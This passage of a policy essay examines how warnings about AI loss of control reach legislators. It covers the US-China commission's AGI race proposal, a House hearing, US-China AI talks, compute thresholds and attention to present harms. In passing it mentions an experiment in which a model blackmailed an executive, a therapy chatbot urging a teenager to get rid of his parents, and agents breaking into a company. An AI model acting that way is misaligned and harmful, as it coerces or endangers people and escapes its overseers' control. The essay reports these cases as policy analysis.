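The Einstein letter, written out of fear of a German bomb, is the famous precedent. A more recent example is the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*. Its first of 32 recommendations was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which it defined as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The commission also called for long-term contracts with AI companies and a "DX" rating for the necessary equipment, which would oblige suppliers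 to fill those orders before others. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. The recommendation did not mention the risk of losing control of such a system.

When Axios (2025) asked about the possibility that no one could control AGI, commissioner Michael Kuiken acknowledged risks along the way but said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese one. His answer addressed who should control AGI instead of whether anyone could. He also said the country should assume that China might be further ahead than it looked, much as the Manhattan Project's leaders had assumed about Germany, and not wait for the intelligence agencies to say so.

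The commission's case doesn't show that warnings cause racing, though. The commission advises Congress on the security implications of trade with China, so it would probably have wanted the US to have any powerful technology first, even without a warning. It is also unclear whether the commission still holds this view, because its 2025 recommendation on advanced technologies, including AI, is in a classified annex, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

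The hearing at which Clark testified is more revealing, because the members responded to warnings on the spot. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, tried to distinguish two races. He said the United States was in a commercial and military race with China that it should win, while the race towards superintelligence was "humanity against time". He warned that there could be a crisis if any nation developed superintelligence, "particularly a hostile Nation like the PRC".

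Representative Dusty Johnson said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members. He recalled Beall as saying that losing the race could trigger a global crisis, and concluded, "We have got to win." Johnson had turned a warning about anyone building superintelligence into a warning about someone else building it first, a mistake that Beall's remark about hostile nations had made easy. Johnson later asked whether putting safety first would slow the country down. Clark compared safety to airbags, which had helped to sell cars, but Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, replied "Absolutely."

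Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi showed a clip from *The Matrix* of people fighting machines that had escaped human control, then warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate this kind of AI. But if such machines escaped, it would hardly matter which country had built them. Ritchie Torres wanted superintelligence pursued with the urgency of the Manhattan Project.

But most of these members didn't need a warning to start thinking about a race. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025), a notice from the week before, had already called the subject an "AI arms race". Some members were also open to restraint. Krishnamoorthi said neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until it was known to be safe, and Seth Moulton proposed an international agreement like the Geneva conventions. Jill Tokuda raised the distinction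 Beall was trying to teach. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that she asked whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could create an independent AI that everyone would have to deal with.

Governments can also respond to a shared danger by talking. At their September 2026 summit, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks might cover AI agents that nobody can control, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

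Both governments are still racing. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and that China objected. The incident channel also still needs rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo says each country would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, then agree with the other on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

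The two governments have not announced any limits on what either may build, so they are still far from the table's last column. They have at least begun to discuss losing control as a shared problem, which Kuiken avoided doing when answering.

### Rules written too soon

Legislators who hear about a danger early have to base rules on whatever they can measure at the time. For advanced AI, this was often training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

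A common approximation for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used × tokens of training text

DeepSeek's V3 model used 37 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). This took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. Although V3 fell below both thresholds, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on it and released in January 2025 rivalled OpenAI's. Beall told the House committee that DeepSeek was "our Sputnik moment".

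This problem gets worse with time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months. If that continues, a capability that first requires 10²⁶ operations will require fewer than 10²⁵ a little over two years later. Companies can also improve a model's answers by using more compute when it responds, which a limit on training compute does not cover.

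Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changeable to support rules based on compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler (2024) defend thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, but only as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. A company can estimate compute before training begins, and a threshold exempts small developers. A threshold is a reasonable way to decide which models need reports or tests, but it was already too crude to serve as the main definition of a dangerous model when DeepSeek released V3.

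A bad rule may also be hard to remove. Companies that have paid to comply may want their competitors to pay too, and a legislature that has moved on has little reason to reopen an old law. Legislators can guard against this with a sunset clause, under which the law expires on a set date unless they renew it, or with a scheduled review. The AI Act, as adopted, requires the European Commission to review it by August 2029 and every four years afterwards. More usefully, the Commission can change the compute threshold without new legislation, and can classify a model below it as posing systemic risk.

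Sunset clauses do not guarantee that anyone will weigh the evidence. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress made 14 of them permanent. The 1994 federal ban on assault weapons expired on schedule in 2004, largely because its supporters no longer had the votes. A safety rule could lapse the same way just as the danger arrives. For a technical threshold, a regulator with power to change the number is probably better than a sunset clause, provided it has staff who know when to change it.

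Beall and Clark both argued at the hearing that having no early rules carries the same danger, because Congress might pass much harsher ones after an accident. Beall blamed such an overreaction for the decline of American nuclear power. His history is too simple, because the government had been licensing reactors for decades and orders for new ones had mostly stopped before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Clark's company also has an interest in avoiding harsh rules, but their general point is sound. Legislators who draft a law in the weeks after a disaster know more about that accident but may have less time to think about others.

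### Attention to present harms

Critics of warnings about extinction say they distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and sexualised deepfakes. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim on the public in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read randomly assigned headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. People were already more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe. The catastrophic headlines increased their worry about catastrophe without reducing their worry about immediate harms.

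This is good evidence about short-term worry among the public, but it applies only partly to officials. People can worry about two things at once, but a minister's time is limited, and a legislator who uses her one question on superintelligence can't also ask about deepfakes. Sisco and colleagues (2023) found that as the Covid-19 pandemic drew attention away from climate change, people who worried more about one did not worry less about the other, which suggests that attention and worry can behave differently.

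The House hearing offers some reassurance, because several members used their five minutes to raise present harms even though the witnesses had described much larger ones. Before turning to AGI, Krishnamoorthi described a therapy chatbot that had encouraged a teenager to get rid of his parents. Shontel Brown spent her time on jobs, and André Carson asked about propaganda. Visible harms may also make an official more willing to hear about distant ones, as ControlAI found with deepfakes.

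There is evidence for the critics in Britain. When the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. Other bodies could still work on bias, and the change may have had more to do with British and American politics than with warnings about extinction. Still, unlike the people in the survey, an institute has to divide a budget among risks.

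The waiting-list trial suggested for Germany could test whether briefings draw officials' attention away from present harms, if researchers also counted legislators' questions about those harms. If the number fell only among legislators invited to a briefing, the critics would be right about officials, despite being wrong about the public.

### Informing early and informing badly

Advisers who raise a false alarm lose credibility mostly because they informed officials badly. If they give a probability and explain what would change it, they lose little credibility when a predicted date passes without the event. Starting early does lengthen the period in which nothing happens, but advisers can use that time to brief officials again on how the forecast has changed.

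Premature rules are more a result of timing. In 2023 even an excellent expert could not have told legislators how quickly smaller training runs would catch up with larger ones, but could have persuaded them to choose a rule that was easy to change. Some partisan hardening may likewise follow any specific proposal, however fairly an expert presents it.

Displacement depends mainly on how much time an official has, and she will not have more time once the experts agree. A briefer can reduce displacement by choosing proposals that address both kinds of harm, such as incident reporting.

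Racing is the harm hardest to attribute to early education. Beall drew the right distinction in June 2025, but Johnson still lost sight of it, partly because evidence of AI's power had arrived before much evidence of lost control. Clark could offer only an experiment in which a model blackmailed an executive at a fictional company. By the September 2026 summit, agents had broken into a real company, which gave governments something concrete to discuss. If Beall and Clark had waited for that evidence, the committee would probably still have held its hearing on the AI arms race, but it would have heard less about losing control.
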